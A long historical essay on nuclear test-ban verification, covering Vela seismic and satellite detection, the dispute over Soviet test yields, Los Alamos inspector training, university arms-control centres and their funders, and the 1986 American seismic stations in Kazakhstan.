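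The National Research Council's 1997 history shows that ARPA's seismic research budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, a cut of more than 80 percent after inflation. It recovered to $18 million by 1982, when the United States and the Soviet Union were again arguing about test limits. Universities received about $6 million a year from 1970 to 1983, but inflation cut the value of that sum by more than half.

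ARPA then shifted towards building data systems, and university involvement shrank. In 1990 Congress took money from the agency to start a university programme under the Air Force. The programme gave out $3.3 million a year from 1993 to 1996. Applicants faced a new budget crisis every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part.

In 1994 the Pentagon handed applied seismology to the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories. According to Jih (2024), in *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification*, the understanding was that the department would build a monitoring programme at the laboratories and keep funding universities and companies through open competition. The department spent about $3.7 million on outside research in 1995 and $4.4 million in 1996, and then almost stopped. By 1997, 38 years after Vela began, most of the money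 for verification science was in the weapons laboratories. The department's own monitoring programme had $69.6 million that year, divided among four national laboratories, while the Pentagon planned to give outside researchers $8.8 million.

### How a legal Soviet test could look illegal

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries observed the limit from 1977, though neither had ratified the treaty. The Soviet government did not publish the yields of its tests, so American analysts had to estimate them from seismic magnitude. They used American tests in Nevada, whose yields they knew, to work out how magnitude depends on yield.

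Richards and Zavales give one relation for hard rock in Nevada and another for the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Here *mb* is the magnitude measured from waves that pass through the Earth's interior, and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: *mb* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Kazakhstan: *mb* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

If the Soviet Union set off exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum, the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150), or about 6.08. An analyst who knew only the Nevada relation would subtract 3.92 and divide by 0.81 to get 2.67, the logarithm of about 467. The legal test would appear to have a yield of about 467 kilotons, roughly three times the limit.

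| True Soviet yield (kilotons) | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada relation (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5.20 | 38 |
| 44 | 5.68 | 150 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 321 |
| 150 | 6.08 | 467 |

Any Soviet test above 44 kilotons would look like a violation on this scale. Even with a perfect formula, the estimated yield would be uncertain, because an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes it by about a third.

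The cause is mostly the rock deep beneath the test sites. Nevada sits where North America is slowly stretching, and the rock a hundred kilometres or so down is unusually hot. Hot rock absorbs energy from seismic waves, especially the short ones used to measure *mb*, so the signal from a Nevada explosion loses much of its strength on the way down. Eastern Kazakhstan has older crust over cooler, stiffer rock, so its waves arrive stronger. Separately, the rock right around the bomb also affects the strength of the signal.

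By the early 1980s American officials applied a correction for the difference, but a smaller one than many seismologists thought right. Subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude, about half of the gap at 150 kilotons, would still make a legal 150-kiloton test look like 264 kilotons. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit.

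Academic seismologists were the most persistent critics. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University's Lamont observatory had first studied natural earthquakes and had used the worldwide network to study faults on the ocean floor. In 1982 he and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey argued in *Scientific American* that the reports of Soviet cheating rested on a badly calibrated curve. In the Columbia University interview *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, Sykes recalls taking part in at least five congressional hearings and meeting resistance from very conservative officials, particularly at DARPA, which had paid for much of the science he was using against it. His account gives only one side of a bitter dispute.

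The CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields in 1986. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with observing a 150-kiloton limit. That year the United States and the Soviet Union also measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces how the talks of 1982 to 1990 produced new verification procedures and changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Baker finds no clear case of a violation of any of the test-ban treaties.

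### Weapons knowledge as detection equipment

Weapons designers knew what a nuclear explosion emits because they had spent years measuring their own. Vela Hotel applied that knowledge to detecting explosions from satellites. In December 1960 the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA began planning the joint satellite system, and the commission developed the detectors over the next two years, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Satellite Systems*. Los Alamos did much of this work. Space has no air to absorb the X-rays that carry most of a bomb's energy, so each satellite had X-ray detectors, with gamma-ray and neutron detectors inside.

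Later Vela satellites also had a bhangmeter, a light sensor that Los Alamos had developed to measure its own atmospheric tests. A nuclear explosion in air flashes twice. The first flash lasts about a thousandth of a second, until the shock wave heats the surrounding air so much that it becomes opaque and hides the fireball. As the shock wave cools, the air clears and a much longer second flash appears. Almost nothing in nature produces this double flash, and the time between the flashes indicates the yield. The first satellites had a design life of six months but worked for five years. Over 21 years, twelve satellites recorded about 40 events, according to *VELA*.

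Nuclear test data also settled the old argument about decoupling. In October 1964 Vela fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, in a salt dome in Mississippi. In December 1966 Livermore and its partners set off the 380-tonne Sterling in the cavity Salmon had left. The cavity weakened the signal by a factor of roughly 70. Latter had predicted a factor of up to 300 and Berkner's panel about ten, while one of the Soviet scientists had suggested in 1959 that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. The factor of 70 for salt that the National Academies cited in 2012 comes from these two shots.

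Sandia, in New Mexico, designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, including the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. Its mathematicians applied related techniques to the unmanned seismic station, an idea the Berkner panel had raised in 1959. With such a station on Soviet soil, the United States would need to know that nobody had faked the readings, and the Soviet Union would need to know that the station sent out no other intelligence. Encrypting the data would meet only the American need. Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues worked on sending the readings unencrypted, with a code attached that only the station could produce. If the code is a digital signature, the host country can check it too but can't forge it. The attestation of AI chips relies on the same principle.

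### Training the inspectors at Los Alamos

Robert Keepin, a Los Alamos physicist, came home in 1966 from two years at the IAEA in Vienna. IAEA inspectors checked nuclear material by sending samples to a laboratory, which destroyed them. This was slow, disrupted the plant and left nothing to measure again if the operator disputed the result, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory account of his work. Keepin set up a programme to develop nondestructive assay, which measures material without altering it. Los Alamos also needed this to keep track of the plutonium and uranium in its own buildings. In 1971 its scientists produced a briefcase-sized, battery-powered gamma-ray detector, which the IAEA used as a standard instrument for years.

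People had to be trained to use the instruments, and in 1973 Los Alamos gave its first course, *Fundamentals of Nondestructive Assay with Portable Instrumentation*. Since 1980 the IAEA has required every new inspector to take a two-week course at Los Alamos in the first year of the job. *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* (Summerscales 2026) reports that by 2023 the laboratory had run more than 400 courses for 7,000 people from over 50 countries, including more than 1,000 IAEA inspectors. These are the laboratory's own figures, but a thousand inspectors since 1980 is about 23 a year, which is consistent with the one introductory class a year, of 10 to 25 people, described in *Experts training experts* (Gibson 2026).

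Trainees learn three main techniques. The first uses gamma rays. Each isotope of uranium and plutonium emits them at particular energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy can identify which isotopes are inside a sealed can. The second counts neutrons to help estimate how much material there is. Atoms of plutonium-240 sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, while most stray neutrons arrive one at a time. An instrument that counts near-simultaneous arrivals can therefore estimate the mass of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays indicate what share of the plutonium is plutonium-240. The third technique, calorimetry, measures the heat from radioactive decay.

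In one exercise, an instructor hands round a container that may or may not hold plutonium, and the class has to determine whether it does. Other cans hold polyethylene or sand around a neutron source, to teach inspectors how packing material can distort a reading. The building holds many kinds of real uranium and plutonium, but its security is simple enough that foreign nationals can start work at 8:30 in the morning. An NPR reporter could visit for *How Do You Find Plutonium?* (2015) only after agreeing not to name, photograph or talk directly to anyone there.

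The course also produces a record of how well people learned, which Vela's funding never produced for seismology. The instructors know exactly what is in each sample, so they can check a trainee's answers. A 1987 conference paper, *NDA (nondestructive assay) training for new IAEA inspectors at Los Alamos*, already included results from these exercises, and Bonner, Geist and colleagues later analysed the accumulated data in *Analysis of Historical Delta Values for IAEA/LANL NDA Training Courses*. The scores measure skill with an instrument in a classroom, but not the ability to notice what a plant's managers have left out of the declaration, which inspectors also need.

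The training benefits the laboratory too. While the detectors collect data, inspectors tell their teachers about problems in the field, and some participants later join the Los Alamos group. The laboratory also encourages its own staff to take leave for temporary posts at the IAEA, according to *International Safeguards at Los Alamos*. Massimo Aparo, whom Summerscales names as the IAEA's head of safeguards, took the course in 1985.

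### The laboratories' interest in testing

Critics of this arrangement object that a laboratory which designs warheads has a reason to oppose limits on them and may slant its technical advice, and they can cite examples from the test-ban debates. Scientists at the RAND Corporation worked out the theory of decoupling in 1958 at Teller's suggestion. Latter, one of its main authors, openly opposed a ban and wrote a book with Teller. At the talks, Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to keep it going. John Foster, Livermore's director, spoke against the 1963 treaty in the Senate. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, urged President Carter not to accept a complete test ban, and Agnew later said that they had changed his mind. *The Politics of Verification* treats the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit as a case of people misusing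 technical arguments so that testing could continue.

But weapons scientists were never united on a test ban. Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, supported the 1963 treaty. Bethe, who had led the theoretical division there during the war, argued for a test ban for decades. The opponents were also right about some of the physics, since the Sterling test showed that Latter's theory was exaggerated but basically sound.

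Laboratory scientists could also report violations that politicians would rather have ignored. On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. Many scientists at the weapons laboratories thought it was a nuclear test. The Carter administration, for which a secret test would have been very awkward, convened a panel of outside scientists, who concluded that the flash probably had another cause. Later evidence from fallout and underwater sound has strengthened the case that it was a test.

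Defenders of the laboratories also point out that nobody else has the knowledge. A university cannot easily keep plutonium for a class to measure, and before Vela no one outside the weapons programmes had recorded a nuclear explosion from close by. This is a good argument for letting the laboratories build equipment and teach, but a weaker one for letting them make the final judgement on whether a treaty can be verified. The critics who corrected the estimates of Soviet yields needed seismic records and published formulas, but no access to warheads.

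The conflict of interest also depends heavily on the task. Training IAEA inspectors helps to stop other countries from building weapons and doesn't require Los Alamos to give up any of its own. A test ban would have ended a large part of the laboratories' work. Their long service to safeguards is therefore little evidence of how impartially they would judge a limit on their own work.

### Vela and the 1963 treaty

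Budgets and equipment lists show that Vela paid for the instruments and for many of the people who used them, but not that it led to a treaty. Defense Media Network credits Vela Hotel with profound consequences for reducing the risk of nuclear war, but the negotiators in Moscow had no working Vela satellite to rely on. The governments signed the treaty in August 1963, it took effect on 10 October, and the first pair of satellites reached orbit six days later. DARPA's *Vela* incorrectly dates the launch to three days after the signing.

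The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on four conditions, which the Kennedy administration accepted to help win over the Senate. Three of these were that the United States would improve its ability to detect violations, keep modern weapons laboratories and continue testing underground. The prospect of better detection through Vela probably made ratification easier, and the laboratories secured their future as part of the same bargain.

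Underground testing is the better case for checking whether good monitoring produces treaties. Seismology received most of the research money and improved enormously. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s it could have met Washington's 1963 requirements. But the superpowers negotiated only a 150-kiloton limit in 1974, and a complete ban did not come until 1996.

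## Histories of university centres and scientists' organizations

Vela paid for seismologists and Los Alamos taught inspectors, but neither programme was meant to train people to advise a government on a whole treaty. By the early 1970s, Paul Doty and McGeorge Bundy were worried about who would do that job next. Doty, a Harvard biochemist, had sat on President Kennedy's science advisory committee. Bundy had been Kennedy's national security adviser and now ran the Ford Foundation, one of the richest charities in the United States. Most of the arms-control experts they knew belonged to the Second World War generation, many of them from the bomb project, and were getting old.

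Steven Miller, a long-serving member of Doty's centre at Harvard, wrote in a 2000 memo that Doty and Bundy feared there would be "no successor generation to replace them". Evangelista (2025), in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, quotes the memo along with letters between the Ford Foundation and Cornell University and some of Cornell's internal papers. Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, calls his account idiosyncratic, and it leaves out Princeton. But his documents are better evidence than most, because letters such as one from 1978 can't be revised in hindsight. The other records are mainly the centres' own annual reports and anniversary articles, which are useful for names and dates, but the centres had donors to please.

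### Ford's $4.5 million and the Harvard centre

According to Harvard legend, Doty and Bundy thought of university arms-control centres over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched the plan on a napkin. Miller thinks the story might be true. In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million, less than Vela Uniform was spending each month in early 1961. According to the foundation's annual report, the money was to train scholars and scientists who could advise on arms control. Harvard received $3 million, and Cornell $400,000 over five years. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an institute in Geneva also got early grants, and Stanford got one at about the same time.

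Bundy, a former Harvard dean, bypassed the Ford Foundation's usual procedures and, without an open competition, gave the money to a few universities that seemed able to lead the field. This was quick, but it left no rejected applicants whose later records could be compared with Harvard's.

Doty's programme opened with eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74. A year later it had 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four. More than 400 research fellows passed through it over the next quarter-century. According to the Belfer Center, as the programme is now called, another $4 million from Ford helped to endow it as a permanent centre in 1978.

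Fellows did their own research, went to seminars with visitors and joined working groups, each of which aimed to produce a book or some journal articles. Some helped teach "Technology, War, and Peace", a course that had 62 students in 1979–80 and covered the history of the bomb, the options for controlling it and the links between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The centre also edited the journal *International Security*, which had about 4,000 subscribers by 1979.

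Ford had wanted to train scientists as well as scholars, but few of the Harvard fellows seem to have been scientists. Neither Evangelista nor the Belfer Center's *Our History* gives a figure. The staff list in the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1978-1979* has 22 people, of whom only three clearly had doctorates in natural science or engineering: Doty, the nuclear engineer Albert Carnesale and the physicist William Colglazier. The list covers only one year, and two of the three were running the centre. Richard Garwin, who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, spent a year there earlier.

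Most of the rest studied politics. Francis Fukuyama, then a graduate student, was working on Soviet policy in the Middle East. Stephen Meyer, who used data to model security problems, wrote about verifying how many missiles a country has when it keeps moving them among many shelters. Harvard mostly taught social scientists enough about weapons to discuss them seriously. That is useful, but the program turned few physicists into advisers.

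The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978* lists where 41 former members had gone. Twenty had gone to universities, and seven worked for the US government or the army. Only one, Anne Cahn, was at ACDA, the government's arms-control agency. The future secretary of state Antony Blinken wrote in *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School*, a 1982 article in Harvard's student newspaper, that about 35 percent of fellows ended up in Washington, but he gave no source. On the 1978 list the share was closer to a quarter, even counting people at think tanks, though some fellows may have moved to Washington later.

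A job in Washington doesn't prove that the centre made the difference. Carnesale brought much of his experience to Harvard with him. He had worked for an aerospace company, then for ACDA, and had been on the American SALT delegation before he joined Doty in 1974. From 1978 to 1980 he led the American delegation to a 66-country study of how nuclear power could help countries get the bomb. Ashton Carter, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics, directed the centre before he went to the Pentagon in 1993, according to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997*. He became secretary of defense in 2015. As an able physicist interested in defence, he might have got there by another route.

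Histories of this kind can show what Ford wanted, how much it paid and who came. But the annual reports don't cover the people the centre turned away, and a committee that chooses well will tend to choose people who would have done well anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the centre helped those it accepted. Doty and his deputy Michael Nacht told Blinken that it was often hard to connect a university centre with a particular policy.

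### Princeton's apprenticeships

Physicists were central to the work of Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel founded it in 1974 in the engineering school, and it moved to the school of public and international affairs in 2001. Feiveson had worked for the US government on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while von Hippel was a particle physicist without such experience.

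*A Scientist in the Public Square* (Cool 2021) describes how von Hippel moved from physics into policy. As a young professor at Stanford, he decided that perhaps one physicist in a thousand made an important contribution to particle physics, and that he would not be among them. In 1970 he and his graduate student Joel Primack studied how the government used its science advisers, and found that officials sometimes used the advisers to make political decisions look respectable. "At that time, there was no beaten path," he says of his move. The government listened to scientists who had worked on the wartime bomb, and he was too young to have done so.

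In 1974 he joined Hans Bethe and others on an American Physical Society study of reactor safety, which he says "made me look like an expert". A few months later he took a one-year research post at Princeton. Although he was one of the programme's founders, he did not become a professor there until 1984.

Von Hippel's early work on plutonium shows how such a physicist worked. After the 1973 oil crisis, governments expected to build many more reactors, and the nuclear industry wanted to extract plutonium from used fuel and burn it in new reactors. Von Hippel thought this would make plutonium much easier to steal or divert to weapons. He doubted that the danger alone would change the plan, so he also worked out the cost. Recycled plutonium saves some fresh uranium, but the plants that extract it are expensive. His calculation, as Hand describes it in *Worriers and Optimists*, showed that extraction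 would pay only if uranium became dramatically more expensive. Anyone could check it without access to secrets. Hand writes that it convinced the Carter administration and that the United States gave up the plan.

Von Hippel probably does not deserve all the credit. Blinken credits the Harvard centre, whose member Joseph Nye co-wrote a study of nuclear power that the Carter administration quickly built into its policy in 1977. Jimmy Carter had made the spread of nuclear weapons a campaign issue the year before, and his opponent, President Gerald Ford, had put commercial plutonium extraction on hold in October 1976. The physicists' numbers may have made the decision easier to defend, but the decision is weak evidence of either university's influence, because both can claim it and Ford had already partly made it.

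The programme also worked on a treaty to stop countries from making more uranium and plutonium for weapons. Such a treaty would leave the old stocks in place, so an inspector who found weapons-grade uranium would need to know when it was made. Hand reports that the Princeton scientists showed how to work out the uranium's age from the products of its radioactive decay.

All uranium contains a little uranium-234, which decays into thorium-230. Producers remove nearly all the thorium when they purify and enrich uranium, so thorium-230 then builds up again from near zero. Uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years, so about 2.8 of every million atoms decay each year. A sample with 28 thorium-230 atoms for every million atoms of uranium-234 is therefore about ten years old, and a sample with 85 is about thirty. If the treaty took effect twenty years ago, the first sample violates it and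 the second is legal. A cheat might leave some thorium in new uranium to make it look older, so an inspector would also want to check a second pair of isotopes.

An undergraduate could do this calculation. It took a policy-literate physicist to see that the treaty needed it.

Princeton's programme teaches by apprenticeship. Students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors work with senior members on a live policy question, and the partnership often continues for years after they leave, according to Mian and Von Hippel (2023) in *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons*. They name fourteen countries from which people have come in recent years and add that some have founded similar programmes elsewhere, but they don't say how many people the programme has trained. Their article is on the website of the MacArthur Foundation, which had given the programme more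 than $18 million since 2001, so they had good reason to describe it favourably.

Sébastien Philippe, a French researcher, is a more recent example. In 2019 the Princeton group obtained an archive of declassified government documents about France's nuclear tests in the Pacific. Working with investigative journalists, Philippe used them to reconstruct the fallout and the local population's exposure, and published the results in a book, *Toxique*. In Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* (2025), he credits the book with the opening of the test archives, better compensation and an apology from the French president. Emmanuel Macron said in Tahiti in July 2021 that France owed Polynesia a debt, but he did not apologise. Philippe now sits on the scientific advisory group of the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. He has done most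 parts of the job, from choosing a problem to advising governments, without working for a nuclear power.

The attention the group receives depends heavily on politics. In April 2009 President Obama called for a treaty to end production of material for weapons. Alexander Glaser, who had recently joined the faculty, described the change to Hand: "Suddenly, you give the same briefings and the room is packed."

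### From Moscow to Princeton

In the 1980s Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Mikhail Gorbachev, invited von Hippel to Moscow because von Hippel chaired the Federation of American Scientists. "The Soviets saw me as being much more important than I actually was," he told Cool. At Velikhov's request, von Hippel explained to Gorbachev how seismic detectors could prove that the Soviet Union was not testing in secret. Contacts like these led to the American seismic stations in Kazakhstan in 1986 and a warhead-detection trial on the Black Sea in 1989.

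Von Hippel also talked with the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev about how few younger Soviet scientists knew anything about arms control. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, these talks led to two schools and a journal. The Princeton group and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology organized the first school, which met outside Moscow for eight days in September 1989. Princeton held the second in August 1990. The students discussed nuclear disarmament and global environmental problems.

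The Moscow institute soon set up its own centre for arms control, energy and environmental studies, which ran the third school in 1991. Small Chinese delegations had attended from the start, and in 1992 the school met at Fudan University in Shanghai. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, took over the meetings and ran them as annual summer symposiums until 2019, and Princeton has run them since 2020.

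More than 500 people from over 40 countries have taken part since 1989, about fifteen a year. In October 2025 there were sixteen participants from eight countries, and their subjects included warhead verification and the monitoring of nuclear fuel. Participants already have scientific training, and they spend the week or so learning what the policy questions are and who else works on them.

The journal *Science & Global Security* began in 1989 with American and Soviet editors. A paper on how to verify the dismantling of a warhead has too little new physics for most physics journals and is too mathematical for most political ones. The journal had referees who could check the calculations in such papers, and it gave young authors publications to list on their CVs.

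### Stanford, MIT and Congress

Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control tried to recruit scientists who already had careers. Spangenburg's *How to Study Arms Control* describes a visit when the science fellowships were three years old and the astronaut and physicist Sally Ride was about to join. Sidney Drell, the physicist who helped direct the centre, wanted to "restock the talent pool" of scientists who could act as critics and consultants.

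Benoit Morel, a 38-year-old particle theorist, accepted a fellowship while he was thinking about what to do next, then decided not to return to Europe to continue his research. Spangenburg writes that his change of career was typical of about half the science fellows. This is the highest rate of career change in any of these records, though Morel's story suggests it was high because physicists who are happy where they are don't usually apply. The other half were also useful for Drell's purposes, since a professor who has returned to physics can still advise on a treaty.

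Jack Ruina of MIT had run ARPA in the early 1960s, when it was paying for Vela. In the late 1970s he and two other MIT professors sat on the advisory committee of the Harvard centre. The committee also included Franklin Long, the chemist who had founded Cornell's programme after working at ACDA, and Spurgeon Keeny, then on leave as ACDA's deputy director. Harvard and MIT also ran a joint summer programme on nuclear weapons and arms control, which appears in The Scientist's *Sponsors With Arms Control Programs*.

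The same directory includes fellowships from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In 1973 the association and several other scientific societies began sending scientists to work for members or committees of Congress for a year. Primack, von Hippel's former student, helped start the scheme after the two of them studied science advice. Fellows learned how hearings and bills work by preparing them. They worked on every subject Congress deals with, and only a few worked on weapons.

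University centres also supplied staff directly to Congress. Stephen Flanagan went from Harvard to the staff of the Senate intelligence committee, which in 1979 had to judge whether the United States could verify the SALT II treaty.

### Scientists' organizations

| Organization | When | Whom it brought together |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | From 1945 | American scientists, with Congress and the press |
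| Pugwash Conferences | From 1957 | Soviet and Western scientists, unofficially |
| Soviet-American Disarmament Study | 1963 to 1975 | Small groups of American and Soviet scientists, with Ford money |
| AAAS congressional fellowships | From 1973 | Scientists and congressional staff |
| National Academy of Sciences' arms-control committee | From 1980 | Senior American scientists and their Soviet counterparts, in private |
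| Union of Concerned Scientists' symposiums | 1992 to 2019 | Young scientists from many countries |

Pugwash is named after the village in Nova Scotia where its first conference met in 1957. Doty attended as head of the Federation of American Scientists. Ruth Adams, the only woman and the only non-scientist there, later directed MacArthur's grants on international security. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

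Doty's group mainly helped American and Soviet scientists get to know each other. Doty helped organize the 1960 conference in the Soviet Union and the 1961 conference in the United States, and the Nuclear Museum counts 42 trips by him to the Soviet Union. At the White House, Bundy had opposed the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for informal contacts with Soviet scientists, but at Ford he paid for a more respectable version under Doty. The group had no formal power. It met under the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, with support from the vice-president of the Academy's Soviet counterpart. The Academy dates the group's Ford funding from 1963.

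The Nuclear Museum says that Doty's group played a valuable role in the negotiations that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. The Americans had the difficult task of convincing their Soviet colleagues that such defences, which look harmless, would lead a rival to build more missiles. Soviet policy moved towards the American view in the late 1960s, but the two governments were also discussing the problem through official channels, and both had seen how much the defences would cost. The group's meetings may well have helped, but the evidence comes mostly from people who attended them.

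Private meetings also continued when the governments were saying little to each other. In October 1982 the National Academy of Sciences sent twelve Americans, including Doty and Garwin, to a three-day conference in Moscow. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control, Professor Says Upon Return From Moscow* (1982) quoted Doty as saying that his hosts thought the prospects for new agreements "very bleak" until the leadership chose a successor to Leonid Brezhnev. This assessment was useful to Washington. Doty stressed that the meeting, one of a series, had none of the publicity of other such conferences. The privacy let the scientists speak more freely, but it also left historians with fewer written sources.

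The same few people were active in several of these organizations. Doty led the Federation, attended Pugwash, ran the Ford study, founded the Harvard centre and persuaded the National Academy to set up its arms-control committee. In 1996–97 the physicist John Holdren, by then at Harvard, chaired both that committee and Pugwash's executive committee. This overlap made it easy for ideas to spread between the organizations, but it also means that adding up their members would greatly exaggerate the number of experts.

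### Experts with a cause

Some critics think the centres taught the wrong thing. Evangelista calls arms control a conservative alternative to disarmament. He cites the Swedish disarmament negotiator Alva Myrdal, whose 1976 book *The Game of Disarmament* accused the superpowers of running the arms race together. In his view, the agreements of the 1970s codified the race, since each side built up tens of thousands of weapons during the negotiations. If so, a centre that trained people to manage such agreements would also have trained them to accept the arsenals.

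The historian Martin Sherwin similarly complained to Blinken that some research centres made "too much of an effort to find creative uses for nuclear weapons". He thought a centre was most helpful as a serious critic that didn't have to share the government's assumptions.

The 1970s record largely supports Myrdal. SALT capped missile launchers at high levels, and the two sides fitted more warheads to each missile. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces abolished a class of missiles, and START cut long-range forces deeply. Governments needed people who understood verification for both treaties. Myrdal's complaint is mainly about what leaders chose to agree on, and more experts would not have changed those choices.

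Other critics, on the right, objected that the centres were campaigning against American weapons. Doty told Blinken that his own centre "definitely has an arms control bias", and Princeton University describes its programme's goal as a world free of nuclear weapons. At Cornell, physicists with MacArthur money combined research with protest. They thought President Reagan's missile-defence plan, known as Star Wars, was infeasible and dangerous, and they organized a boycott of it with colleagues at the University of Illinois. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top 20 departments had pledged not to work on it.

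The weapons laboratories had an interest in testing, and many of the university experts had a cause, but neither fact makes a calculation wrong. Sykes and his colleagues won the argument over Soviet yields because their opponents could check their figures, and von Hippel's cost estimates could be checked too. The source of the raw data matters more than these motives. An outside expert who depends on a government for measurements can't correct that government if it stops sharing them.

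### When the foundations lost interest

In 1978 Ford tried to ensure that Cornell's programme would outlast Ford's grants by offering $500,000 for an endowment if Cornell added $250,000. Cornell also had to give the programme $30,000 a year on top of the endowment's income, and to increase that sum as the university's budget grew. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted and said the university would seek more money for the endowment.

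Cornell put in the $250,000 but, according to Evangelista, never paid the annual $30,000, although it gave some office space and administrative help. The annual sum would be worth nearly $150,000 today, enough for a junior researcher or two. In 1983 a vice-president, Robert Barker, wrote in a memorandum that the university might be "delinquent" in its commitment, but nothing happened. Evangelista raised it with the university again in 2016 without success. He belongs to the institute that lost the money, so he has a stake in the matter, but the letters support his account. Ford could have demanded its endowment back, but by the time anybody complained, Ford's staff had changed and it had moved on to other subjects.

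The end of the Cold War led funders to withdraw most of the remaining money. Ford turned to social justice and education at home. MacArthur had been the most generous funder of the 1980s. In Adams's seven years as director, her programme gave $133 million to 655 recipients. It kept making grants in the 1990s but widened them to include migration and the environment, and it ended its general support for Cornell's programme. The peace research institutes that European governments had funded since the 1960s in Stockholm, Oslo, Frankfurt and elsewhere carried on, but the United States had nothing comparable.

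Harvard's endowment protected its centre from this, and the Belfer family endowed the centre again in 1997. But an endowment doesn't necessarily keep an institution on one subject. Harvard's security fellows for 2002–03 included one researcher studying British and American security policy from 1865 to 1929 and another studying Israeli-Palestinian violence (Harvard Gazette, 2002). The centre now also works on climate, energy and terrorism. These are reasonable things to study, but a donor who wants verification experts in thirty years would have to specify that in the terms of the gift.

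In 2002 MacArthur offered universities money to create faculty posts for natural scientists who would teach and do research on security policy, on condition that the universities kept paying for the posts afterwards. Evangelista writes that many of the recipients spent the money on posts they already had, though he gives no count. Cornell did create a new post, shared between its peace studies programme and its department of science and technology studies. Rebecca Slayton, the second person to hold it, is still in the post. A funder who wants new experts could ask for proof that the job is new before paying.

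MacArthur returned to nuclear issues in 2015 with what it called a "Big Bet", and spent $100 million on it by 2020. Its evaluators then found that the world had about as many nuclear weapons as before and considerably weaker agreements to control them. The foundation made some final grants, including $1 million to Princeton, and left the field. The evaluators' findings were correct, but they were a bad way to judge the spending on training. A doctoral student who began in 2015 would barely have finished by 2020, and no university programme could have stopped the United States and Russia from abandoning treaties.

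Carnegie Corporation of New York renewed its core grant to Princeton's programme in December 2025, partly to train experts in verification. On its website, Carnegie describes grants to the programme that each last between two and three and a half years. A doctorate in physics usually takes five or more, so the programme cannot promise a student funding for the whole degree from one grant.

Government funding has been no steadier. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most employees of the United States Institute of Peace, which had paid for doctoral fellowships, and ended Minerva, the Pentagon's programme for university social science.

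Private funders can also influence what people study. In 2015 Judith Reppy of Cornell and her colleague Catherine Kelleher applied to the MacArthur Foundation to continue a project on abolishing nuclear weapons. Its staff told them to change the subject from disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". The conservative Smith Richardson Foundation paid for Evangelista's book on Russia's wars in Chechnya, and an official there asked him not to mention the foundation's support.

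In 2017 Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from the Charles Koch Foundation for a joint fellowship programme (Charles Koch Foundation, *MIT and Harvard Kennedy School Launch Collaborative International Studies Program*, 2017). The foundation's money came from oil and other industries, and its founder favours a smaller American role abroad. At Cornell, Reppy and the institute's steering committee refused to seek a grant from the foundation, partly because it had a reputation for attaching political conditions. Miller defended Harvard's decision to Evangelista, arguing that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars. That argument would justify taking money from almost anyone. A better defence would be that the grant's terms were public and the university alone chose the fellows.

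## Experiments: joint field trials and warhead inspection without disclosure

Between 1986 and 1990 American, Soviet and British teams held four sets of trials to test particular ways of verifying an agreement. An instrument either picks up a signal or doesn't, so the results were easier to establish than a university centre's effect on policy, which the centre could seldom prove. The trials also left readings and dates, so some of what the participants said afterwards can be checked.

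### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set up the first trial with private money. In May 1986 its physicist Thomas Cochran proposed at a workshop in Moscow that American and Soviet seismologists jointly run stations near each country's nuclear test site. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing the year before and wanted a permanent ban, which President Reagan opposed. According to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), Velikhov had his government's approval within six days and NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, about 200 km from the Soviet test site.

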